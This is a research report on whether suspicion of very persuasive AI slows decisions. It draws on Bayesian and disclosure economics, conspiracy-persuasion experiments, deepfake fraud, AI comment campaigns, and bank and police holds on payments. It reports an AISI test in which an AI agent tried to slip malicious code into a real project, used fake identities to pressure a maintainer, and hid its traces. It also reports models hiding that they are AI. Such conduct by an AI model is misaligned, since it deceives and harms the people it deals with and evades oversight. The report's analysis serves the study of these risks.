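The bargaining games are a poor guide to how long an institution would take, because players only hear an offer and think about it. They don't verify anything or wait for a committee. In the invented planning example at the start of this report, the AI needed 50 days when nobody suspected it, and checks and queues took 45 of them. If officials deliberated a third longer over the AI's case, as players may have done in the groups labelled entirely AI, the five days of deliberation would grow by less than two, compared with the 20 days that a second review added.

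Players in these games also lose money by waiting. In Osaka, the second player lost 60% of the value of a deal with each rejection, and in the three-player game everyone lost money every second. This gives players a strong reason to settle, even with an opponent they dislike. An official who takes another month usually loses nothing, while the developer keeps paying interest on the land. The official may also be blamed if the AI has misled her. Both differences suggest that the games understate how much a suspicious institution would slow down.

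They are more informative about first reactions. Knowing that they faced an AI mostly did not make people freeze or reject whatever it proposed, which would have shown within seconds. In Osaka, people accepted 86% of the AI's first offers on the spot, close to the 88% they accepted from each other. If an institution slows down, it is therefore probably because it decided to check something, rather than because its staff hesitated over a machine's offer.

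Even a short hesitation can matter when decisions are made only on fixed dates. Suppose a planning committee meets every 30 days and suspicion makes an officer finish her report one day later. Usually the report still reaches the same meeting, so the decision isn't delayed. About one time in 30 it misses the meeting, and the developer waits another 30 days. The average delay over many applications is still one day.

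## When is it rational to distrust a very good arguer and check first?

It is rational to check first when a persuader could have argued equally well for a bad proposal, and when the mistakes that checking would prevent outweigh the time and effort it takes. A persuader's skill is a reason for distrust only when it makes good and bad proposals look alike. If checking would take too much time or effort, it is rational to refuse the proposal, which takes hardly any time.

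### Two advocates for one building

Suppose a planning officer thinks a proposal is as likely to be good as bad before she hears any argument. An ordinary advocate can make a compelling case for 80% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones. (All the figures in this example are invented.) If she hears a compelling case from this advocate, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the probability that the proposal is good:

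(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The first bracket is the chance that a proposal is good and gets a compelling case. The second is the chance that a proposal, good or bad, gets one.

Now a superb AI takes over. It can make a compelling case for 99% of good proposals and 95% of bad ones:

(0.5 × 0.99) ÷ (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.51

The AI's case may be better in every respect, but it should barely change the officer's mind, because she would almost certainly have heard one just as good even if the building were a mistake.

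The officer's best choice also depends on the stakes. Suppose a good building is worth 10 to the town, a bad one costs it 20, and a refusal is worth 0. A check that always reveals the truth costs 4.5, including the delay. After a compelling case from the ordinary advocate, approving at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. Checking first is worth 0.8 × 10 − 4.5 = 3.5 on average, because she then approves only good proposals.

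| After a compelling case | Ordinary advocate | Superb AI |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the proposal is good | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Value of approving at once | 4.0 | −4.7 |
| Value of checking, at a cost of 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| Value of checking, at a cost of 6 | 2.0 | −0.9 |
| Value of refusing | 0 | 0 |

With a check at 4.5, the officer should approve the ordinary advocate's proposal at once and check the AI's. With a check at 6, she should refuse the AI's proposal without checking it, even though it is slightly more likely to be good than bad.

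The AI's skill therefore slows her down only if the check costs between 4 and about 5.1. Below 4, she should check the ordinary advocate's proposals too, so the AI waits no longer than a person would. Above 5.1, she should refuse. If she starts with a more optimistic prior of 0.6, the range widens to between about 2.9 and 6.1.

The developer gains nothing from the AI's extra skill. The ordinary advocate wins approval for half of all proposals, while the AI wins it for 49.5%, and only after a check. The officer also does worse with the AI. Her decisions are worth an average of about 0.6 per proposal, down from 2 with the ordinary advocate and close to the 0.5 she could get by ignoring all arguments and checking every proposal.

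She may not know who wrote the case. If there is a 5% chance that the superb AI did, her belief after reading a compelling case falls from 0.80 to 0.77, and checking becomes slightly better than approving. Such a small chance is enough because approving was only half a point better than checking to begin with. Still, the example shows how hidden AI could slow decisions on human advocates' proposals, as Gausen and colleagues feared.

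### How the persuader chose the facts

A persuader can make a good case for a bad proposal without lying, by choosing which facts to mention. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on rationality and AI, illustrates this with a coin in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*. The coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads two thirds of the time or one that lands heads one third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads.

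Yudkowsky points out that the right conclusion could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose what to report. If the speaker picked those three flips before seeing the results, the chance that the coin favours heads is 89%. If the speaker always reports three heads when there are at least three, the chance is 59%. If the speaker always reports every head, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the chance is only 6%.

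Economists had already studied listeners who reason this way. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), a salesman can withhold facts about a product but can't misstate them. If the buyer can tell he is withholding something, she should assume the worst, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". The salesman then does best to disclose everything.

Suppose developers have flood reports graded from A to D. A developer with an A will show it. Officials then know that a developer who keeps quiet has a B at best, so anyone with a B will show it too, and so on until silence means a D.

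This reasoning fails when there is too much to read. In Milgrom's second version, the buyer can take in only some of the facts. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the least favourable one he saw. An officer reading an AI's submission is in a similar position, because the AI can search thousands of documents for the few facts that help the developer.

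*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that shows how selection can make evidence almost worthless. One player draws balls from an urn that is equally likely to be red or yellow, and may show one to a second player, who guesses the urn's colour. Balls marked A, the best evidence for red, make up 45% of the balls in the red urn and 10% of those in the yellow one. If the first player draws one ball and shows an A, the urn is red with probability 0.82. If the first player draws 50 balls and shows the one that best supports red, an A leaves the probability at about 0.50, because even the yellow urn yields at least one A more than 99% of the time.

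The evidence becomes worthless partly because A is the highest possible grade. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017) found in *Strategic Sample Selection* that selection can make evidence more informative if the listener expects it and random errors follow a bell curve. An officer may therefore learn more by comparing the AI's case with the best cases it has made for other buildings than by asking whether the case is compelling.

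Rappoport (2025) proved in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* that a listener who expects a persuader to have more evidence will respond less favourably to every possible message, whatever the listener's preferences. He connects this with a finding that jurors who knew more about forensics were less likely to convict on the same evidence. An AI known for finding every fact that helps its case would therefore persuade officials more easily if they underestimated how much evidence it could find.

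A second persuader on the other side can supply what the first left out. Yudkowsky thinks two opposed arguers are almost as good as one impartial investigator when a question has only two sides. Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that a sophisticated listener who knows what the facts could be and what the parties want may not need a second persuader. They also found that competition generally isn't enough to protect an unsophisticated or badly informed listener. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, Milgrom and Roberts also showed that all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known. This condition could fail if a developer's AI and a residents' AI both preferred to leave out a problem that would embarrass both sides.

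### A persuader that plans for the doubt

A persuader can gain by limiting what the evidence reveals. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate and must by law report the result. The investigation that wins him the most convictions incriminates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones.

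A prosecutor designs an investigation to get convictions. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates the 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is then as likely to be guilty as innocent, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts all 60, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and knows the prosecutor's aim.

The same method works in the planning example. When a check takes 4.5 off the officer's result, she has no reason to check once she believes a proposal has a 77.5% chance of being good. The AI can bring her to that point by making a compelling case for every good proposal but only 29% of bad ones. She then approves 64.5% of proposals immediately. Her average result rises from 0.6 to 2.1, so both sides do better than when the AI argues equally well for almost everything.

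This fits a more general result by Matysková and Montes (2023), which *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2025) summarises. A persuader that can provide information without using any resources can do best by providing enough that the listener doesn't investigate further. The possibility that the listener will check can therefore improve a decision without slowing it.

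Making checks easier can also backfire. Lukyanov and Safaryan studied a persuader that has to spend resources to provide information. In some cases, easier checks led it to provide less, and listeners checked more often but ended up knowing less. In *The (Human) Sampler's Curses*, Thordal-Le Quement found that biased experts imitate unbiased ones to discourage people from seeking a second opinion, so people can be worse off when consulting experts becomes easier.

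The AI gains from holding back only if the officer can rely on it to do so. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the persuader can't distort or conceal the results. A developer could promise that its AI will drop most bad proposals but secretly instruct it to argue for all of them, so an officer who can't see the instructions should believe the AI's case no more than before. Binding, auditable disclosure of an AI's instructions, which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recommend, could therefore help honest developers get faster approvals.

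### Refusing to be moved

Some people can't tell whether an argument is good. The blogger Scott Alexander (2013) describes this experience in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. He read a book arguing for a bizarre version of ancient history and found it obviously right. He then found the rebuttals obviously right, and then the rebuttals to those. He broke out of this cycle by reading other cranks, whose theories seemed just as well proven but contradicted one another.

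He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and should accept what professors of archaeology believe. If a false argument sounds as convincing to him as a true one, being convinced gives him no evidence that the argument is true, and he should keep his earlier belief. The equivalent in the planning example is an advocate who makes an equally compelling case for good and bad proposals.

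Someone who keeps an earlier belief can still have reason to check. If the planning officer ignores the AI completely, she still thinks the proposal has a 50% chance of being good, and a check at 4.5 is barely worth doing. If she thought the chance was 1%, she should refuse without checking. Someone following Alexander's approach would therefore refuse strange ideas quickly and check plausible ones.

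He acknowledges that this approach has a downside. People who still let arguments persuade them are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but they are also the only ones who can discover that a basic belief is wrong. He limits the approach mostly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about.

### Can AI argue as well for false claims as for true ones?

The case for distrust depends on a persuader being almost as convincing when it is wrong as when it is right. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI instructed to argue for or against it. A fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

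The table gives the average change in belief on a 100-point scale, and the percentage of the AI's claims that an automated fact-check rated false when the AI was arguing for the theory.

| AI | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
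| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

Without an instruction to be accurate, most of the models were about as persuasive when they argued for false theories as when they argued against them, so a convincing conversation was poor evidence of which side was right. In the first experiment, participants even rated the AI's arguments as slightly stronger when it argued for a false theory.

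Very large changes of mind were better evidence. In the first experiment, 16% of participants shifted their belief by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. If someone who started at 0.5 treated a shift that large as a compelling case, these rates would justify a belief of about 0.70. In the planning example, approving is better than refusing at that level of belief, but checking first is still better than skipping the check, even if it lowers the payoff by 4.5.

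Requiring the AI to be accurate made it much less persuasive when arguing for false theories but hardly affected its persuasiveness when arguing against them. This is partly because in about 15% of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, the AI didn't, and often argued against it instead. Even without being told to be accurate, GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most of the conversations where it was told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points.

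These results support the premise of the planning example but don't provide its numbers. Costello and colleagues measured how far beliefs moved, not how often an AI could make a compelling case, and participants had no chance to investigate before answering. Inventing a traffic survey may also be harder for a developer's AI than inventing a story about a secret plot.

In *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky argued that a hired arguer's conclusion shows only who paid more. In a reply, *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (2023), the blogger dkl9 mainly argues that many false claims are too hard to defend convincingly, so a convincing case is still some evidence. The superb AI's 99% and 95% reflect this difficulty, but the difference between them is too small to matter much.

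### When less checking is enough

Checking may take little effort. In the first experiment, participants heard the case for a theory, and then a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it started. An officer who can look up a traffic count in a minute has little reason to refuse, or to wait weeks for a second review.

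But a conclusion can be wrong even when each claim behind it checks out. Even the AI told to be accurate raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, apparently by leaving out context and emphasising suggestive facts. A check that misses such omissions is worth much less. If it passed every good proposal and one in five bad ones, checking the superb AI's proposal at a cost of 4.5 would be worth about −1.4, and the officer should refuse the proposal without checking it.

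A persuader with a good record can also deserve quick approval. Suppose the superb AI still makes a compelling case for 99% of good proposals, but its developer withdraws enough bad ones that it does so for only 20% of those. The officer's belief that a proposal is good then rises to 0.83 after a compelling case, and approving at once is worth about 5, more than with the ordinary advocate. The AI's skill is an advantage here because the officer knows that it doesn't argue for every proposal.

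A financial stake can work similarly. If the developer had to cover the town's loss of 20 on a bad building, approving the superb AI's proposal at once would be worth about 5.1. In *Relational Communication*, Kolotilin and Li (2019) studied repeated dealings in which an informed party and a decision-maker can pay each other. They found that such payments can always let the decision-maker learn everything the other party knows, though this isn't always the best arrangement. The officer has neither reason to trust a developer that will never apply again and has posted no bond.

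Refusing to listen to interested parties also has a downside. If the officer refuses every proposal from the superb AI because a check costs 6, the town loses every good building along with the bad ones. The buyers in the card game of Ert and colleagues similarly lost money by ignoring sellers who usually told the truth. *Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission* (Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani, 2016) shows that decisions based on a biased expert's advice can be more precise than decisions based on the decision-maker's own research, when both are equally good at gathering information.

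Yudkowsky also warns against dismissing unwelcome arguments just because someone selected them. People who already know the best arguments for their own side have no reason to assume that the other side is hiding new ones. So an officer who has studied a site for years should discount a developer's case less than an officer who is new to the site.

### Do real listeners discount enough?

People become more sceptical of selected evidence, but not as much as they should. In the urn experiment, 414 students played 30 rounds each. When the first player had drawn only one ball and showed an A, the other player put the chance of a red urn at 0.82 on average, which is correct. When the first player had 50 balls to choose from, the average was 0.64.

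The ideal answer differed slightly from 0.50 because some players avoided showing misleading evidence even though it cost them money. Given how people played, Farina and colleagues' estimates imply that listeners discounted selected evidence about two thirds as much as they should have in three of four comparisons, and four fifths as much in the other. In another laboratory experiment, *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, people who could disclose two attributes expected listeners to grow more suspicious if they disclosed only one, but the listeners didn't.

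The students also knew how many balls the first player had drawn, but an officer has to guess how much material an AI searched and how easily it could have argued the opposite. She may discount its argument too little if she thinks of it as an ordinary advocate, or too much if she has heard that it never loses an argument.

Discounting too little doesn't necessarily speed up a decision. Suppose a check costs 6. An officer who treats the superb AI as an ordinary advocate gives its case a probability of 0.80 and approves at once. One who discounts it fully gives the case 0.51 and refuses at once. An officer who, like the students, discounts it only partly arrives at 0.64 and finds a check just worthwhile, so she takes the longest to decide.

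## What do institutions do when they suspect manipulation?

Institutions that suspect manipulation usually delay only the suspicious request while someone investigates. British banks can hold a payment for three extra business days, and police in Singapore can restrict a person's bank account for a month at a time. Almost nobody has measured how well these delays work. In other cases, the institution became suspicious only after it had paid or voted, so there was no delay.

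Someone who doubts a request can check who is making it or whether it is a good one. A planning office makes an *identity check* when it phones a developer to confirm that an email really came from the firm. It makes a *merits check* when it sends someone to count the cars on the road outside the site. The phone call takes minutes and the traffic count may take weeks, so the delay depends heavily on which check the office chooses.

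Identity checks do little against an AI that is open about what it is. If a planning office already knows that a developer's AI wrote an application, it learns nothing about the building by confirming this. The best-documented cases involve impostors or hidden AI, so they are better evidence of how institutions react to suspicion than of how they would treat an AI that persuades openly.

### Checking who is asking

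In January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. The message said a secret transaction was necessary, according to the police account in the South China Morning Post. The employee was suspicious at first, but he then joined a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues. All of them were *deepfakes*, AI-generated imitations of real people.

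The police said he felt reassured because the others on the call looked and sounded like people he knew (Dezeen). He put his doubts aside and sent the fraudsters $25.6 million in 15 transactions (Fortune, 2024). Arup later confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images (Building Design, *Cyber attack believed to have originated in Hong Kong*).

The fraudsters ran the call that served as the identity check. The employee discovered the fraud when he asked headquarters, which the fraudsters did not control. He could have asked before any of the 15 transfers, and doing so would probably have delayed a genuine payment by a few hours at most. The demand for secrecy may have discouraged him from asking.

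British banks run a simpler identity check called Confirmation of Payee, which compares the name the payer typed with the name on the receiving account. It covers about 99% of transactions on Faster Payments, the country's main system for instant transfers, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026). The check can expose a fraudster who poses as the payer's builder but has an account in another name. If a fraudster instead talks the payer into a worthless investment and gives his real account name, the names will match, so the check can't expose him.

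Identity checks can also catch manipulation that people miss when they judge only the arguments. Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts that posted more than a thousand comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Some accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

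The researchers wrote in a draft paper that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments, Live Science reports. Reddit did better by looking for fake accounts. It removed 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, although the order of events is somewhat unclear.

The members of the forum were there to judge arguments, and many arguments are equally good whoever makes them. But a personal story is evidence only if it happened. When a trauma counsellor describes what her patients go through, readers can't check the claim separately from the person, so checking who she is becomes part of judging her argument.

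The forum's members had no chance to slow down, because the researchers disclosed the accounts only after the experiment had ended. Reddit took down all the accounts and their comments and considered legal action, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The researchers apologised and permanently stopped using the data.

The university said it was investigating and the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. It stood by its approval of the study but had given the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

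Punishment may discourage the next manipulator without delaying anybody's request, but only if the culprit has something to lose. It is less likely to work on an anonymous operator, who can open new accounts, than on a university, which has a reputation to protect.

### Checking what they ask for

Using new identities doesn't help a persuader if the institution judges only the request. In July 2026, judging requests this way protected an open-source software project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to.

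The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a cybersecurity exercise for AI agents. To find out the most the models could do, it gave them internet access and switched off some of their developers' safeguards. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real project during the exercise. Although nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone, the agent researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and created several fake identities to press one of them for approval.

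A maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it. A member of the public who also had doubts opened the code only in an isolated environment built for that purpose. After a public challenge to the proposed change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity.

Blocking the agent's account would therefore have achieved little. Reading the code worked because whether code is malicious does not depend on who submits it or how many accounts recommend it. The maintainer did not need to know that an AI was behind the accounts. The maintainer also did not need to add a new step in response to suspicion, since careful projects review outside code anyway.

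The project's success gives only modest reason for confidence in human review. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier. If a more skilled agent wrote code whose flaw took a day to find instead of an hour, a maintainer would have to spend longer reviewing every contribution or accept more risk.

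AISI took up to three days to become suspicious of the agents, whose unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of its systems. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour.

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. It found no resulting harm. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that this incident and similar ones at AI companies had different causes but shared one failure, which was that nobody was monitoring the tests.

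### When the evidence is a crowd

Checking a message's content helps less when the message persuades mainly by showing how many people agree. California's South Coast Air Quality Management District, which covers more than 17 million people, faced this problem in 2025 when it was considering rules to encourage a switch from gas heaters to electric heat pumps. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Did Fake Comments Sink SoCal Clean Heat Rules?*, the district received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, which its spokesperson called "an unusually high number".

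A newspaper investigation carried by GovTech later traced more than 20,000 of the opposing comments to CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. Public records showed the link, and the district's staff confirmed it. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. Canary Media reports that he is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility.

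The district's staff checked the letters' claims. Many letters called the proposal a ban on gas appliances, which it no longer was, so the staff wrote a reply to the misinformation, according to LAist. Some of the letters came from real public officials. Five local bodies had sent nearly identical text drafted by a consultant for a business group, BizFed. Four passed resolutions, also drafted by the consultant, that referred to an older version of the rules. An identity check would not have flagged these letters and resolutions, because the officials really had adopted them.

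But the comments also seemed to show that thousands of residents objected, and correcting the claim about a ban did not address that. Twenty thousand emails are evidence of widespread opposition only if residents knew about them and agreed with them. Whether an AI wrote them matters less, because someone can ask an AI to write up a complaint she really has.

An office can test this by phoning a random sample of commenters and asking whether they sent the messages. If each call takes five minutes, calling all 20,000 would take one person about ten months of working time, but calling 200 would take about two working days. If half of those 200 had sent their messages, the office would know the true share to within about seven percentage points. The estimate would be worse if many people didn't answer, but even a rough one would distinguish a real movement from a mostly invented one.

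The board voted 7–5 against the rules in June 2025 and sent them back to a committee, LAist reports. It isn't clear how much the comments contributed. One changed vote would have produced a tie, so the comments could have mattered even if they influenced few members. But a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue if the rules passed, and some members gave this as a reason for voting no. In the Orange County Board of Supervisors' *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling* (2025), board members who welcomed the result emphasised that more than 250 people had spoken against the measure.

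The following year, environmental and health groups called for an investigation into the comments. By then the board had voted, and the district had not announced when it would take up the rules again.

Postponing the vote to investigate would also have favored one side. The campaign wanted to keep the existing rules, which would have stayed in place during the investigation. Defensive slowing can help a persuader who wants nothing to happen, though it hurts a developer who needs an approval. Such a persuader could even gain by making its campaign look suspicious, if the office responded by postponing the decision instead of discounting the comments.

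### Holding one payment

In banking, the law limits how long suspicion can delay a decision. Britain's rule responds to *authorised push payment fraud*, in which a fraudster persuades people to send the money themselves. The bank knows who the payer is in these cases, but has to find out whether someone has deceived them.

A British bank must normally deliver a payment by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (HM Treasury, 2024) have allowed it to hold a suspicious payment until the end of the fourth business day after the order. To do so, the bank must establish reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer by the end of the first business day after the order.

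The bank may use the extra time only to contact the payer or someone else who can help it decide. It must tell the payer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything it needs from them, unless telling them would be unlawful. It also has to cover any interest or charges that the delay causes, even if it never makes the payment.

The extension is measured in business days, so it can last longer than the 72 hours the government describes. A payment ordered on a Thursday would normally arrive by the end of Friday, but the bank can hold it until the end of the following Wednesday, five days later.

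In its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, defines suspicion as more than speculation but less than knowledge. An unusual payment gives a bank reason to ask questions, but it is not necessarily suspicious, because even customers with regular habits sometimes make unusual payments.

The FCA also expects the bank to release the money as soon as it is satisfied, rather than routinely waiting until the fourth day. A delay doesn't give the bank any new grounds for refusing a payment, so within a few days it must either pay or find a proper reason to refuse.

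Banks also use the wait to change the payer's mind. During the FCA's consultation, some respondents pointed out that a payer who trusts a fraudster may go to another bank if the first one refuses the payment. The FCA confirmed that a bank may try to talk the payer out of making it. Some banks told Frontier Economics that they had set up or expanded specialist teams for this work, which often involved long conversations aimed at "breaking the spell".

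The hold therefore gives someone else time to reach the customer and change their mind. A few days may be enough, since a single corrective conversation reversed the effect of a false argument in the experiment by Costello and colleagues. But a scam victim who has trusted the fraudster for months may be harder to persuade.

Firms seem more willing to delay payments when they have to refund scam victims. Since October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to refund eligible victims up to £85,000. Some were already doing so under a voluntary code. Of 12 firms outside that code, six told Frontier Economics that they had introduced or changed payment delays since 2023, compared with two of the 11 inside it. Frontier categorised the firms' written answers itself, and the firms outside the code may have been catching up because their controls were weaker. But several of them also said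 in interviews that they had acted because they expected to have to pay refunds.

No public figures show whether the holds work. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), an official review of the government's cost estimates, accepted a forecast that the rule would save businesses about £9.3 million a year, but rated the plan for monitoring the results as weak. In June 2026, a member of parliament asked how often banks had used the holds in 2025 and how much fraud they had interrupted. The minister replied that the Treasury does not collect such data, according to Parallel Parliament's *Payments* (2026).

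The delay rule was also outside the scope of Frontier's evaluation. Firms gave Frontier no comparable figures on how many payments they held, how long these took or how many turned out to be legitimate. One firm said it had held more payments at first, but had since resolved them faster and stopped fewer genuine ones. The FCA has told banks to record the length and outcome of every delay, so the banks may have the evidence.

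National fraud figures don't separate the effect of holding payments from the effects of refunds, warnings and better detection. Frontier found that scams fell from about 23,300 a month before the refund requirement to 20,400 after it. But losses from this kind of fraud rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million, according to a Reuters report by Seers. Frontier's count also leaves out payments abroad, which the power to delay doesn't cover. Scams involving those payments rose by about 8,700 cases a year, possibly because fraudsters moved to where the checks are weaker.

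### Stopping someone who still believes

A delay of a few days may not be enough for a victim who still trusts the scammer. According to Singapore Law Watch, Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, in force since 1 July 2025, is for people who insist they are not being scammed despite evidence that they are. The police can order banks to stop such a person from transferring money, using cash machines or drawing on credit, but the person can still get money for bills and groceries.

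China Daily (2025) reports that the police may do this only as "a last resort", after other attempts to convince the person have failed. An order lasts up to 30 days. The police can extend it up to five times, for about six months in all, or cancel it early if they think the danger has passed. The person can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, but the order stays in force during the appeal, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act*.

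In this arrangement, the person the scammer has persuaded suspects nothing, so someone else who is suspicious slows the decision down on their behalf. Unlike a warning, this can help someone who doesn't believe they are being scammed. But a mistaken order takes away an innocent person's control of their money for weeks, which is presumably why the law requires the police to try persuasion first.

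Such a delay is useful only if the police act quickly. According to The Star's *Police can freeze bank accounts for scam protection* (2025), Sun Xueling, a minister of state, told parliament that the police should be able to impose or lift an order within hours, because a victim might otherwise lose their life savings. The orders go to seven major retail banks by default, and the police can include others.

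The police have rarely used the power. In the seven and a half months between the law taking effect and 15 February 2026, they issued 12 orders and lifted one of them, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). They seem to be using the power only as a last resort, as the rule requires, though the number could also be small because they learn about most victims too late.

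Scam cases in Singapore fell by 14.4% in the first half of 2026, and losses by 17.9%, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). A dozen orders are too few to explain the fall, which the police credit to several measures, including directives to Apple, Google and Meta about impersonation scams. To judge the effect of the orders, we would need to know how much those 12 people would otherwise have sent and whether they went back to the scammer afterwards.

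### Slowing everyone down

Britain and Singapore delay only suspicious cases, which keeps the total delay small. The British government's best estimate was that about 0.12% of payments would raise a possible fraud alert. If banks held all of these for the full 72 hours, the average delay across all payments would be about five minutes. Holding every payment for an hour would cause more than eleven times as much total delay.

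Although 99.88% of payments went through, delays harm some customers more than others. Payment firms told Frontier Economics that they were particularly worried about business customers, because a delay can disrupt payrolls, supply chains and property purchases. Larger businesses can agree with their bank that the delay rule won't apply to them. This protects them from mistaken holds but also removes a defence against the kind of fraud that Arup suffered.

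Checks on everyone can drive away honest customers. A participant in Frontier's evaluation supplied figures on payments that customers start from a shop's website or app and approve through their bank. When one payment firm began asking customers to use a card reader the first time they paid a shop this way, the share of payments completed fell by around 10 percentage points. The participant has an interest in fewer checks, and some of the lost payments may have been fraudulent, but a drop that large probably included many genuine purchases. Those customers gave up because paying had become a nuisance, not because they suspected anyone.

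A planning office would face the same choice. Suppose it receives 100 applications a year, five of them look manipulative, and a second review takes 20 days (these figures are invented). Reviewing only those five would add 100 days of waiting in total, while reviewing all 100 would add 2,000. If the office could review only one file at a time, reviewing every application would also create a queue, because one year's applications would take more than five years to review.

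A general check doesn't depend on anyone becoming suspicious in time. AISI moved toward such checks after July. It already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations, and is now adding them to the type of exercise in which the incident occurred. Staff will have to justify giving agents internet access each time instead of allowing it by default. AISI admits that it accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as the models improved.

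It is also adding monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a test. This monitoring can cover every test but interrupt only those that go wrong, so it should cause much less delay than asking a person to approve each step. Justifying internet access, by contrast, takes staff time even when the test turns out to be harmless, as 112 of the 122 runs in July did.

AISI is also searching past evaluations for incidents it may have missed. It had scanned about 40,000 transcripts, containing close to four million messages, when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company was also analysing the AISI incident and three others in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems.

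## When would suspicion fail to slow a decision?

A person or institution can still decide quickly when dealing with a very persuasive AI if they don't notice the AI, trust it from experience, can't wait, or can check its claims quickly. Hiding an AI is technically easy, and AI assistants that warn people about manipulation have worked well in small experiments. The evidence on familiarity is mixed. In one quiz experiment, people followed an AI's advice less the longer they dealt with it.

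### When nobody notices the AI

Someone who wonders whether they are talking to an AI can ask, but they may not get a true answer. When Gausen and colleagues put 20 versions of the question to six text models, most models given a human persona disclosed that they were AI less than half the time. When instructed to hide it, every model disclosed it in fewer than 1.5% of cases. Adding an instruction to always disclose raised the rate, but it stayed below 25%.

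The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which are now old, and each conversation was a single question in English. Newer models may be more candid. But the counterpart also has to ask, and Gausen and colleagues point out that people in the riskiest situations may not think to.

Hidden AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/changemyview seem to have changed more minds than about 98% of the forum's real users, according to *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026). Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, adds that contractors rating arguments for OpenAI placed the same model, GPT-4o, at only about the 78th percentile. The Reddit accounts could invent personal histories, which may explain part of the difference.

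A hidden persuader also needs an opportunity to persuade. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which 3,160 people used a chatbot on a platform the researchers had built. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot spent eight weeks covertly promoting a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation that openly argued for the policy moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much.

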